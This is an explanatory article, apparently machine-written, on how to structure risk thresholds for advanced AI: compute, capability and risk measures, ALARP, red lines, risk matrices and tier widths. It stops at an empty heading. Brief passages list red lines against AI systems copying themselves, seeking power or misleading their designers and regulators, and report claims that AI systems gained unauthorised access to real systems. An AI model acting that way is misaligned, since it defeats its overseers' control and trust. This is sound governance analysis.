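# How to structure risk thresholds for advanced AI: how many tiers, and whether to separate them by harm, capability and training compute

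## What is a risk threshold, and what can it measure?

In AI governance, a threshold is a limit, fixed in advance, beyond which a developer must take further action, such as adding safeguards, notifying a regulator or keeping a model off the market. A risk threshold expresses this limit as a likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation and nuclear regulators used numerical limits of this kind long before anyone proposed them for AI. AI companies have mostly set thresholds based on what a model can do, without stating the likelihood of harm.

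A hypothetical company has just finished training a model. In its tests, volunteers with no laboratory training who used the model got much further in planning how to grow a dangerous virus than a second group who had only a search engine. The model also writes better code than anything else the company sells, and a competitor will release a similar model within a month. The company has to decide whether to release the model as it is, release it with some biology answers blocked, or hold it back.

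A risk threshold lets a company decide how much danger it will accept early, when it is under less pressure, rather than when it is learning what it would have to give up to be cautious. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies choose how much risk is acceptable but must write the answer down beforehand, so they cannot loosen it as a release approaches. This protection is only partial, because a company that follows the code may still update its framework between releases if it logs what it changed and why, according to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

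### How much risk, and compared with what

Risk means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, most simply by multiplying the two. Suppose the company estimates that, with no safeguards, there is a 30 in 10,000 chance each year that somebody uses the model in an attack that kills 10,000 people. That comes to 30 expected deaths a year, although in nearly every year nobody would die.

The company then adds filters and identity checks that defeat nine attempts in ten. The chance falls to 3 in 10,000 and the expected deaths to three a year. This is the residual risk, which is what remains after safeguards. Now suppose that two-thirds of the remaining attacks would have happened without the model, because the attackers could have used textbooks and a search engine instead. The model then adds only 1 in 10,000, or one expected death a year. This is the marginal risk, which is what a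 model adds to a stated baseline (here, a world with search engines but without the model). A company with a limit of two expected deaths a year would release the model if it counted marginal risk, but not if it counted residual risk.

So a limit on marginal risk means little until the developer states the baseline, and developers have not agreed on one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's own previous model and competitors' models as baselines. If the baseline is the latest model, it changes with each release. Suppose the invented company releases ten models in a row, and each adds one expected death a year compared with the one before. Every release stays within the two-death limit, but together they add ten expected deaths a year. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling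 frog" dynamic. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they allow no added risk, so increases cannot accumulate.

When a decision involves weighing deaths against money, governments use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount they count as the benefit of preventing one expected death. If that value is $10 million, a measure that lowers the chance of dying by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people has a benefit of $10 million, or $100 per person, because it prevents one expected death. The life is called "statistical" because nobody can say which of the 100,000 people would have died. At the same value, filters that cut expected deaths from 30 to 3 a year are worth $270 million a year.

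### Counting thresholds and tiers

Thresholds divide a scale into tiers, each with its own required actions. If the company sets a single threshold at two expected deaths a year, it has two tiers, and it may release a model below the threshold but not above it. If it adds a much lower threshold, say at one expected death in a hundred years, it has three tiers. In the bottom tier it doesn't have to do anything more, in the middle tier it has to keep reducing the risk, and in the top tier it may not release the model. The reductions in the middle tier usually continue until going further would cost grossly more than it is worth, a rule that engineers call ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable".

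Published sources do not all count this way. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), the memo of an expert workshop at Oxford, uses "tier" for the band. Its sample scheme of acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable systems has four tiers and therefore three thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts about "two tiers of risk thresholds", meaning two lines, one for unacceptable risk and one for broadly acceptable risk, which together make three bands. In the EU code, in the copy kept by the Future of Life Institute, a model has "reached" or "exceeded" a tier, which also sounds more like a line than a band. Counting the lines in each scheme helps show whether an apparent disagreement about the number of tiers is real.

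### Three things a threshold can measure

Anyone setting a threshold has to choose which quantity it applies to. Most proposals for AI thresholds use training compute, capability or risk. The invented model has a value for each.

| Measure | Reading for the invented model | Usual job of a threshold on it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3 × 10²⁵ operations | First filter: picks out models for a closer look |
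| Capability | Novices get much further with it than with a search engine | Trigger: tells the developer when to add safeguards |
| Risk | After safeguards, a 3 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people | Statement of how much harm is acceptable |

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can calculate it from its hardware and plans before training begins, and an outsider with access to the records can check the figure. No other measure is available so early or with so little work. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order, since rescinded, put duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶. The invented model would fall under the European rule but would not have fallen under the American one, and nothing about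 the virus can be learned from either result.

The standard complaint about compute is that it is a poor measure of risk. A respondent to the public consultation that Schuett and colleagues ran beside their survey called it "only a crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy for risks". Estimating risk from compute takes two inferences, from the size of the training run to the model's abilities and from those abilities to harm, and either can fail. Better training methods, for example, produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, cites the compute used in pre-training (the first and largest stage of training a language model) as a good example of how a proxy can go wrong. It also says that a system trained on particular kinds of data might be dangerous in one area while scoring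 poorly on general tests. This is as much a problem for general capability benchmarks as for compute.

Compute therefore has a limited role. In the autumn of 2024, Schuett and colleagues asked 166 experts to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, the experts agreed fairly strongly (1.20) that nobody should use compute alone to decide whether a system's risk is unacceptable. They agreed less strongly (0.68) with using it to identify systems that need further scrutiny.

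**Capability** is much closer to harm. Developers measure it by setting the model tasks, paying people to provoke bad behaviour from it, and running uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who don't, as the invented company did with its volunteers. Caputo and colleagues consider such tests relatively simple to run. Outsiders, including government institutes, can run their own.

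However, the results are only lower bounds on what a model can do, because better prompts or tools might improve its performance. Abilities are also uneven, so a model that fails an easy step may manage a harder one that nobody tested. Even a perfect test would not measure how many people want to grow the virus, whether they can buy the equipment, or how quickly a health service would spot the first cases. Ziosi and colleagues make the same criticism of company thresholds in general, arguing that they use capability as a stand-in for risk and often neglect the surrounding threats, which makes it harder to justify any particular set of safeguards.

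OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's thresholds, specifies how severe a harm must be but not how likely. It defines a "High" capability as one that significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, meaning the death or injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' published documents, therefore gave OpenAI's framework 0% for stating its risk tolerance in fully quantitative terms.

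Authors use "capability threshold" in two ways. Some take safeguards into account, so a model able to help with the virus has not crossed the threshold while adequate safeguards are in place. Others define the threshold by ability alone, so the same model has crossed it and needs safeguards. The second usage is plainer because it separates what a model can do from whether the safeguards work. (A threshold that rules out a capability regardless of safeguards is usually called a "red line".) In both usages, the threshold's main purpose is to indicate when a developer needs additional safeguards, and the surveyed experts agreed (at 1.21) that it should do this.

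**Risk** is what people ultimately care about, and it is by far the hardest to estimate. Ziosi and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that limit, a fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have one such failure about every 33 years. Aircraft engineers can work with a probability that small because they have long records of flights and failed parts.

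AI developers have nothing comparable. The UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, brought together specialists from AI, aviation and nuclear power at the AI Action Summit in France. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, their account of the meeting, gives two reasons why likelihoods are hard to estimate. The systems are new and constantly changing, with few past incidents to count, and they are general-purpose. Some participants objected that nuclear power was also new when its thresholds were first discussed. That answers the point about novelty better than the point about generality, because reactors don't have the open-ended range of uses that language models do.

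Some harms are easier to quantify than others. Caputo and colleagues think cyberattacks are a promising place to use numbers, because there is an existing rate of attacks to compare against, many victims already report them, and poorly defended systems should be breached before well-defended ones, so small losses give some warning of large ones. They find the severity of losing control of an AI system hard to estimate because the possible outcomes differ so widely, and they suspect that damage to fundamental rights may never be quantifiable. Where a harm can't be quantified, they would have developers describe representative scenarios in advance, and use capability tests only where scenarios don't work either.

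Uncertainty matters most when an estimate is close to the threshold. Suppose the invented company's estimate of three expected deaths a year could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The true figure could then be anywhere from 0.3 to 30, a range that includes the limit of two, so the company can't tell which tier the model belongs in. This helps to explain why the surveyed experts agreed that risk thresholds should inform release decisions (average score 1.22) but averaged 0.00 on a strict rule against releasing any model over the threshold. Schuett and colleagues attribute the lack of support for a strict rule mainly to unreliable estimates. The experts mildly supported (0.56) using risk thresholds less directly, to help decide where to set capability thresholds.

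Risk thresholds are still useful because anyone who sets one has to state how much harm is acceptable, and other people can then dispute the figure. Participants at the summit meeting worried that precise probabilities can hide how much the figure is a value judgement. This worry is reasonable, but a capability threshold depends on the same judgement and usually gives no figure to dispute.

### The Seoul commitments and the choices they left open

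Many companies publish thresholds because they promised to. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them, including Google, OpenAI, Samsung and Zhipu.ai, agreed to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They also agreed to proceed with a model only if residual risk stayed below those thresholds and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy it. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online archive of AI policy documents. The commitments are voluntary, and twelve companies had published frameworks by the time of the scoring exercise in late 2025.

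The signatories left themselves free to define thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, the setting in which a model is used, or other relevant factors. They can also choose how to arrange those thresholds. The invented company would have to decide how many tiers to have, and whether deaths and economic losses should share one scale or have separate limits. It would also have to decide whether help with biology, skill at cyberattacks and the ability to act autonomously each need their own thresholds, and how many thresholds training compute should have, if any.

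## Is one limit on unacceptable risk enough?

The simplest design has one threshold. The developer may proceed if the risk is below the threshold, and must otherwise either reduce the risk to below it or stop. The Seoul commitments come close to this design.

The invented company from the previous section has a limit of two expected deaths a year. The estimate for its model is three after safeguards, so it can't release the model yet. If it blocks more biology answers and the estimate drops to 1.9, it may release the model immediately.

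A single limit is easy to explain and fairly easy to enforce, since an inspector only has to decide whether a model has crossed it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls for thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on that decision. A single limit is also hard to bargain over, because the sales team can't argue that a safeguard costs too much when the rule doesn't consider cost. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* describes thresholds for intolerable risk as one of the only mechanisms by which companies may be willing to refuse a release.

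But the pressure moves to the estimate. If the company's analysts estimate 2.1 expected deaths, everyone at the company has a reason to look for an assumption that would make it 1.9. An enforceable limit therefore needs someone outside the company to check the estimate. Schuett and colleagues report the concern that AI companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold, and say that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and governments to enforce them.

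The main weakness of a single limit is that it gives a company no reason to reduce risk further once its model has passed. Suppose that another filter would cost $1 million a year and cut the model's expected deaths from 1.9 to 0.4 a year. A government that values a statistical life at $10 million would value that reduction at $15 million a year, but the company could comply without buying the filter.

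Aviation addresses this weakness with additional rules. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which compares nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration supplements its one-in-a-billion limit with rules on how manufacturers design aircraft and how airlines maintain them. Airlines also use safety management systems to look for new hazards in daily operation. In Europe, the regulator may require further safety measures when it finds a new risk. These requirements keep safety work going even when risk is already below the limit. An AI developer that adopted only the numerical limit would leave out most of this system.

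### Red lines

A red line is the strictest kind of single limit, because a developer that reaches it can't add safeguards and carry on. If the invented company had an ordinary capability threshold for help with dangerous viruses, it could still release a model that crossed the threshold, as long as the filters were good enough. A red line at the same level would rule out the release however good the filters were.

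The best-known list of red lines comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, agreed in Beijing in March 2024, contains five.

| No AI system should ... | What a tester would have to settle |
|---|---|
| copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | How much approval is enough when developers already use AI to build AI |
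| take actions to unduly increase its power and influence | What counts as "unduly" |
| substantially increase the ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | What counts as "substantially", and compared with what |
| be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | How large a loss is "serious" |
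| be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines | How often is "consistently" |

The right-hand column shows why it is difficult to call these lines clear. Most of them contain a word of degree, so someone has to choose a level before anyone can test whether a system has crossed the line, and that choice reopens the argument over where to draw it. The line on copying also makes an exception for a system that copies itself with human approval, which is itself a safeguard.

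The list also mixes capabilities with behaviour. A system crosses the cyber line if it is able to carry out a damaging attack, even if it never does, but it crosses the power-seeking line only by acting, at which point a ban comes late. The signatories would therefore require developers to show convincingly beforehand that their systems will not cross the lines, using tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A later statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, would have developers demonstrate this to their national authorities. This is hard, because a developer can show that a model has an ability far more easily than that it lacks one.

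Governments have shown interest but have not committed to a list. FAR.AI, a research organisation, reports in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* that the scientists presented the Beijing proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic. In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, a much larger group issued the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asks governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent figures and over 90 organisations support it, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer; and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

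The campaign offers examples of red lines without endorsing any particular one. It sorts them into limits on how people use AI and limits on what AI systems do. Limits on use avoid much of the measurement problem. For instance, a ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to an AI system applies to every system, so no one has to estimate a model's capability to decide whether a government has broken the ban. The organisers also argue that red lines are the lowest common denominator between states, since even rivals want to avoid disasters that cross borders. That seems right, but such limits cover only the extreme cases and leave developers free to do as they like short of them.

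Since then, diplomacy has advanced more than the definitions have. The seventh Athens Roundtable, a meeting on AI governance, held closed sessions on how to set measurable and enforceable red lines, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). In September 2026, 22 political leaders called on UN members to explore an institution that would bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the leaders did not specify the thresholds and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories. The leaders also said that AI systems had recently gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Whether such a break-in would violate the Beijing line on cyberattacks depends on how independently the system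 acted and how much damage it did, and the statement gives no figure for the damage. UN secretary-general António Guterres closed a special summit on AI safety in Barbados by asking member states to *begin* discussing a common framework for managing AI risk, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports.

### How early should the line come?

A developer that waits until a harm is plainly intolerable acts too late, particularly if its measurements are poor. To avoid this, Raman and colleagues at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity recommend setting thresholds for intolerable risk at about the level of a "substantial" increase in risk, which leaves a margin before the increase becomes "severe".

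A model crosses Raman and colleagues' threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it is substantially more useful to somebody planning an attack than the baseline sources of internet archives, scientific papers and technical manuals, even if it doesn't match a human expert. For models with open weights (trained parameters that anyone can download and alter), they suggest staying well below expert level, perhaps halfway. The developer can't withdraw such a model if the estimate turns out to be wrong. Similarly, for autonomy, they say that if the red line is a model that replicates itself, the working threshold should come several levels earlier.

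Raman and colleagues don't want the line so low that any measurable effect crosses it, because a developer that ran careful tests would then fare worse than one that ran sloppy tests and found nothing. A 10% gain on one measure, such as the accuracy of participants' answers, might be detectable without being substantial. In that case the developer should test further and invest in safeguards, and may continue. The weakness is that they don't put a number on "substantial" either. They define it as greater than detectable, which sets a minimum and leaves the rest to judgement.

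A threshold should come with a rule for handling uncertain results. Suppose the threshold is a 10-point improvement in novices' scores on a planning task, and a study finds an average improvement of 8 points, with a confidence interval from 3 to 13. The average is below the threshold, but the upper end of the interval is above it. Raman and colleagues say a developer might compare either figure with the threshold, but should run a larger study if the interval overlaps it. Using the upper end is safer, and it gives developers a reason to run larger studies, because a narrower interval makes it easier to stay below the threshold.

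They also recommend that some thresholds take no account of safeguards. In early 2025 they considered virtually all guardrails unreliable, since users could bypass them with prompts or remove them with further training. While that remains true, such a threshold works like a red line. They want some thresholds to lead only to stronger risk management rather than a halt. For example, a developer might tolerate a model that teaches novices about such weapons if reliable estimates showed that the novices had almost no chance of obtaining the materials. They prefer to set the threshold low when those estimates aren't available.

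Raman and colleagues focus on thresholds for intolerable risk, but they also describe a distinctly lower "critical" level at which regulators might keep a model out of particular uses. For example, a model with a slight tendency to leak private data could be unfit to process health records but suitable for plenty of other work. They define the critical level by any substantial increase in capability or risk, which is also roughly where they put the working threshold for intolerable risk, so it is hard to tell how far apart the two levels are. The idea is still sound, because a single limit doesn't account for risks that are too large to ignore but too small to justify stopping.

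### Two thresholds, with a duty in between

British safety regulation divides risks into three tiers. Risks above an upper threshold are unacceptable, and risks below a lower one are broadly acceptable. The tier between them is ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), where the operator may proceed but must keep reducing the risk.

The usual thresholds for nuclear power are 1 in 10,000 a year (upper) and 1 in a million a year (lower). Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung brought these figures into the AI debate in their 2024 paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (the later account of the summit meeting has the same title). They give both figures per plant-year, meaning the chance of an accident at one plant in one year. Elsewhere, the paper cites Britain's Health and Safety Executive for a limit of 1 in a million on the yearly risk to an *individual*. Anyone who applies these numbers to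 AI needs to know whether they refer to the risk of an accident or the risk to one person.

Whether a model's risk is acceptable can depend on whether the thresholds apply to an event or to a person. A model that creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people is exactly at the upper threshold if the thresholds apply to the event. If they apply to a person, and the attack could strike any of the world's eight billion people, each person's chance of dying in it is about 1 in 800 million a year. That is about 800 times lower than the lower threshold, so the same model counts as broadly acceptable.

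Limits on individual risk make sense for a power station, where the people in most danger live nearby and bear a large share of the risk each. They make much less sense for a technology that spreads its risk thinly over everybody. If each of eight billion people faced a 1 in a million chance of death from AI every year, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year. A developer that wants to use the British design should therefore state its thresholds as the yearly chance of an event of a given size. (Safety engineers have a tool for this, the F-N curve, which lowers the permitted frequency as the number of deaths goes up.)

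American nuclear regulation uses the same two numbers differently. Behrens and Özcan report that operators must keep the risk of damage to the reactor core below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the risk of a large release of radioactivity below 1 in a million. Each number is a single limit on a different event, with no middle tier in which the operator must keep improving.

### What ALARP would cost

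The model with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing 100,000 deaths causes an expected 10 deaths a year. Suppose the regulator places it just inside the middle tier, and a new safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent an expected 5 deaths a year. At $10 million per statistical life, that benefit is worth $50 million a year.

An ordinary cost-benefit test would require the safeguard only if it cost less than $50 million a year. Under ALARP, the developer may refuse only if the cost is *grossly* disproportionate to the benefit. If the regulator takes "grossly" to mean ten times, the developer must pay up to $500 million a year. The $10 million and the factor of ten are assumptions for this example, and the $500 million limit is proportional to each.

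The sum shrinks as the risk does:

| Yearly chance of the attack, before and after | Expected deaths prevented a year | Counted benefit | Most that ALARP requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 | 5 | $50 million | $500 million |
| 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 40,000 | 2.5 | $25 million | $250 million |
| 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 80,000 | 1.25 | $12.5 million | $125 million |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 2 million | 0.05 | $0.5 million | $5 million |

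This is also why there is a lower threshold. Once the chance has fallen to 1 in a million, halving it again is worth half a million dollars a year. If the developer and the regulator kept reducing the risk, they would soon spend more studying safeguards than the safeguards could be worth.

The cost of a safeguard includes the value of the legitimate work it prevents, as well as engineers' salaries. If a filter stops vaccine researchers from getting useful answers, their lost work is part of the cost. A safeguard that costs $20 million to run and prevents $600 million worth of legitimate research a year would fail the test in the first row, so the developer could leave it out.

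A single limit at 1 in 10,000 wouldn't require the developer to make any of these reductions. The ALARP duty would cut expected deaths from 10 a year to fewer than one after four halvings, provided that safeguards costing less than the maximum were available each time.

### Is ALARP too vague?

Koessler and colleagues note that ALARP is commonly criticized as vague and as stifling innovation. It is indeed vague. Suppose the halving safeguard costs $200 million a year. The developer has to buy it under a disproportion factor of ten, but not under a factor of three, which puts the ceiling at $150 million. Descriptions of the principle also vary. Behrens and Özcan describe it first as reducing risk to the lowest level that is economically and technically feasible, and later as reducing it until further cuts would be disproportionately costly. A rich company could feasibly spend billions on a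 safeguard that saved one expected life a decade, so the two descriptions can require very different levels of spending.

Still, only the middle tier is vague. The upper threshold is as sharp as a single limit in the same place. Below it, a single limit would impose no duty to reduce the risk, which hardly seems better than a vague duty. The complaint about innovation is stronger here, since under a factor of ten a developer must give up as much as $500 million for a reduction in risk that the government itself values at $50 million. A regulator that finds this excessive can choose a smaller factor and keep the design.

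A more serious problem is that ALARP needs an outside judge, even more than a single limit does. In Britain, nuclear operators submit a safety case, a document that sets out the hazards and shows why no further reduction is reasonably practicable, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation judges each case individually. Behrens and Özcan find that AI risk management relies mainly on companies governing themselves. A company that applied ALARP to its own models would choose the factor, estimate the benefit, add up the cost and then decide whether the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A single limit would leave it fewer numbers to adjust.

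### Catastrophes that nobody can undo

Cost-benefit tests work best for losses that are small relative to society as a whole and frequent enough for people to learn from them. A government that spends too little on road safety this year will see the deaths and can spend more next year. An irreversible catastrophe may leave no chance to correct the mistake, and averaging losses over many years is little help if there may be no later years to average over.

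The same two fixed probabilities can't serve as limits for both a large accident and the end of humanity. If the attack killed all eight billion people instead of 100,000, a 1 in 10,000 chance a year would mean 800,000 expected deaths a year. Halving that risk would be worth $4 trillion a year, and with a factor of ten, ALARP would require spending up to $40 trillion a year, more than the yearly output of the United States. These figures count only people now alive. Even a 1 in a million chance a year, which is on the edge of broadly acceptable by the British figures, would mean 8,000 expected deaths a year.

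Most of this argument is about where to put the upper threshold. ALARP applies only to risks below that threshold. If a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction is intolerable, the regulator should set the threshold for extinction far lower, and no cost-benefit calculation could then justify a model that exceeds it. Raman and colleagues similarly call intolerable risks "absolute" and argue that no benefit would justify failing to make every reasonable effort to avoid them. For lesser risks, they want regulators to give guidance on weighing a model's risks against its benefits.

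However, "absolute" can't mean a probability of zero. Nobody could prove that a model has no chance of contributing to a catastrophe, just as no engineer could prove that an aircraft has no chance of crashing. Someone still has to decide how small a chance is acceptable, and calling the risk absolute makes that figure harder to discuss in public.

### Where the benefits of a model come in

Neither design discussed so far gives much weight to the model's benefits. A single limit ignores them, and ALARP counts them only when a safeguard would reduce them. Medicines regulators give benefits a larger role. Behrens and Özcan report that the US Food and Drug Administration sets some upper limits on rates of adverse events, but that manufacturers mainly have to show in trials that a drug's benefits to patients outweigh its risks. Denmark's regulator judges risk relative to benefit rather than in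 absolute terms, and can revise its view as reports of side effects come in after launch. Japan's regulator decides case by case.

This approach allows a high risk where the benefit is high. Doctors treat advanced cancer with drugs that no regulator would approve for headaches. An AI company might reasonably argue that a model that speeds up the search for new antibiotics deserves more leeway than one that writes advertising copy.

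But a patient who takes a drug gets both the benefit and most of the risk, and can refuse it. An engineered virus could kill people who never used the model and had no chance to refuse the risk. The medicines precedent is therefore a poor substitute for an upper limit on catastrophic risk. It is better suited to risks below the limit, where regulators have to decide how much usefulness to give up for a little more safety, and to harms that fall mainly on the model's own users. The Danish practice of reopening the question after launch would suit AI under either design, because people keep finding new uses for a model after its release.

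### Could any frontier model be broadly acceptable?

To place a model in the bottom tier, the developer has to show that the chance of disaster is below something like 1 in a million a year. This looks out of reach at present for the most capable models. If the best estimate were 1 in a million but could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, the true figure might be as high as the upper threshold of 1 in 10,000, so the range of uncertainty would cover the whole middle tier. Better safeguards wouldn't solve this on their own, because the developer would also have to show how well they work, more precisely than anyone has yet managed.

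A developer can make a decent case that an older, smaller model adds almost nothing to the risk if thousands of people have used it for years and it provides little more information about viruses than a school textbook. A bottom tier for such models would spare their developers much paperwork and let inspectors spend their time on riskier models.

For frontier developers, then, the British design may amount to one upper limit plus a standing duty to reduce risk even below that limit, with no lower threshold they can realistically reach. This still differs from a single limit, because the duty would require the invented company, at 1.9 expected deaths a year, to buy the $1 million filter.

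## When do more than two thresholds help?

The invented company has three tiers, divided at 0.01 and 2 expected deaths a year. It could add more thresholds, but each is worth having only if crossing it triggers an action that no other threshold triggers. Otherwise the company would spend time working out which side of the line each model is on and then do the same thing either way.

Two additions would pass this test:

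| Expected deaths a year | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | Nothing more |
| 0.01 to 0.2 | Keep reducing the risk |
| 0.2 to 2 | Also limit the model to customers whose identity it has checked |
| 2 to 200 | Keep the model off the market |
| Above 200 | Also stop training until it can secure the model |

The new line at 200 is useful because release and training are separate decisions. A sufficiently dangerous model could do harm without being released, if a thief copied it or it acted on its own inside the company. A single line for both decisions would lead the company either to halt research on models that are safe enough to study or to release models that are safe only in the laboratory. A further threshold at 0.5 that also limited the model to checked customers would add nothing.

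### The four tiers in the Oxford memo

Caputo and colleagues offer their four tiers (acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable) as an example. They think the right number depends on how much risk society will tolerate and on where each risk comes from. In their scheme, some safeguards apply to every system that reaches a tier, and others are meant to move a system into a lower tier. If no safeguard brings the risk to an acceptable level, the developer should not deploy the system.

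The two middle tiers differ partly in their safety buffers. Caputo and colleagues want each higher tier to have a larger buffer and to require stronger evidence from anyone who wants to shrink it. A "dangerous" system would therefore need a wider margin from its threshold than a "risky" one.

The value of extra tiers also depends on who chooses the safeguards. If the company chooses, it can use any mix that lowers the risk far enough. It might compare a technique that cuts successful misuse by 10% for $500,000 with other ways of getting the same reduction. The company then mainly needs to know which risk threshold it has to get below. Extra tiers matter much more if a regulator lists the required safeguards for each tier, regardless of cost, because each tier needs its own list. Caputo and colleagues see a case for fixed requirements while the science is young, particularly for protecting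 model weights from theft.

Like Raman and colleagues, they accept that an extremely capable system might be unacceptable whatever its safeguards, as long as attackers can remove or bypass them.

### What a risk matrix hides

Developers can sort systems into tiers with a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity. In Caputo and colleagues' illustrative example, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm or a 1% chance of a serious one might be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first or a 5% chance of the second might be unacceptable. That leaves little room for the tiers in between. For the minor harm, "risky" and "dangerous" would both have to fit between 85% and 95%, and few forecasters can tell an 88% chance from a 92% one.

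A matrix with wider cells has other problems. Suppose the invented company uses this one:

| Yearly chance | Fewer than 100 deaths | 100 to 9,999 deaths | 10,000 deaths or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | Risky | Dangerous | Unacceptable |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | Acceptable | Risky | Dangerous |
| Less than 1 in 10,000 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Risky |

Two hazards in the centre cell can both count as "risky" even though one has more than 6,000 times as many expected deaths as the other. A hazard with a 1.1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing 110 people has about 0.01 expected deaths a year, while one with a 0.9 in 100 yearly chance of killing 9,000 people has 81.

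The matrix can also put hazards in the wrong order. The company's own model, at three expected deaths a year (a 3 in 10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths), falls in a "dangerous" cell, while the hazard with 81 expected deaths a year is only "risky". Reversals like this are most likely when the most severe hazards are also the rarest, as seems true of AI. In such cases a matrix can rank hazards less accurately than a random ordering would.

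A developer could improve its ratings by splitting one hazard into several. A 2 in 100 chance of a cyberattack that kills 1,000 people is rated "dangerous". If the developer lists five kinds of attack separately, each with a 0.4 in 100 chance, each is rated "risky", although the expected number of deaths is the same.

*A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* advises against ranking threats by category, because the method can reverse the true order and hide differences of several orders of magnitude. It also reports the argument that simple rankings are transparent, need less data and are more likely to be of use to officials in a crisis. Those advantages are a reason to show people a matrix after doing the calculation. A developer that has numbers for likelihood and severity can compare the expected harm with its thresholds directly. If it lacks those numbers,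 it can still fill in a matrix, but the matrix will make its guesses look more exact than they are.

### How wide does a tier have to be?

Thresholds on a numerical scale avoid the problems of the grid, but the company still has to estimate where each model falls. Suppose its estimates have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, so that about two-thirds of them are within a factor of ten of the true figure. Suppose also that a model's true risk is 0.63 expected deaths a year, which is the middle of the tier from 0.2 to 2 on a logarithmic scale.

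The company will put the model in the right tier only if its estimate is off by less than half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about three. If the errors follow a bell curve, this happens 38% of the time. The company places the model too low 31% of the time and too high equally often.

If the tier runs from 0.002 to 2, it spans three orders of magnitude. The company then places a model in the middle of the tier correctly 87% of the time, because the estimate must be off by a factor of more than about 30 to put the model in a different tier.

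| Width of the tier | Correct for a model in the middle | Correct for a model just inside an edge | Average over the whole tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 order of magnitude | 38% | 34% | 37% |
| 2 orders | 68% | 48% | 61% |
| 3 orders | 87% | 50% | 73% |

Wider tiers make classification more reliable because fewer models are close to a threshold. They don't help a model right next to a threshold, since the estimate is about as likely to fall on one side as on the other. Better measurement also improves reliability. If the company halved its error to half an order of magnitude, a tier one order wide would be as reliable as a tier two orders wide is now.

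Narrow tiers are sometimes less of a problem than the 38% figure suggests, because with tiers one order of magnitude wide, the company would still place the model in the right tier or a neighbouring one 87% of the time. A mistake of one tier does little harm if one tier requires monthly tests and the next requires weekly tests, but it could cause deaths or lose the company a year's sales if one tier allows release and the next forbids it. A developer can therefore use narrow tiers where duties rise gradually, but needs wide ones on either side of a line where duties change abruptly.

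A safety margin makes the errors less dangerous. Suppose the company treats a model as over the two-death line whenever it estimates the risk at more than 0.2 deaths a year, a margin of one order of magnitude. It will then misclassify a model whose true risk is exactly two deaths a year as below the line 16% of the time instead of 50%. But it will also raise more false alarms, holding back half of the models whose true risk is only 0.2.

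A margin can also take up the whole width of a narrow tier. If every tier is one order of magnitude wide and every threshold has a margin of the same size, each model moves up a whole tier, which has the same effect as lowering every threshold by one order of magnitude. Caputo and colleagues want margins that match the measurement error and grow towards the top, so the higher tiers would need to be wider too.

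### OpenAI's change from four levels to two

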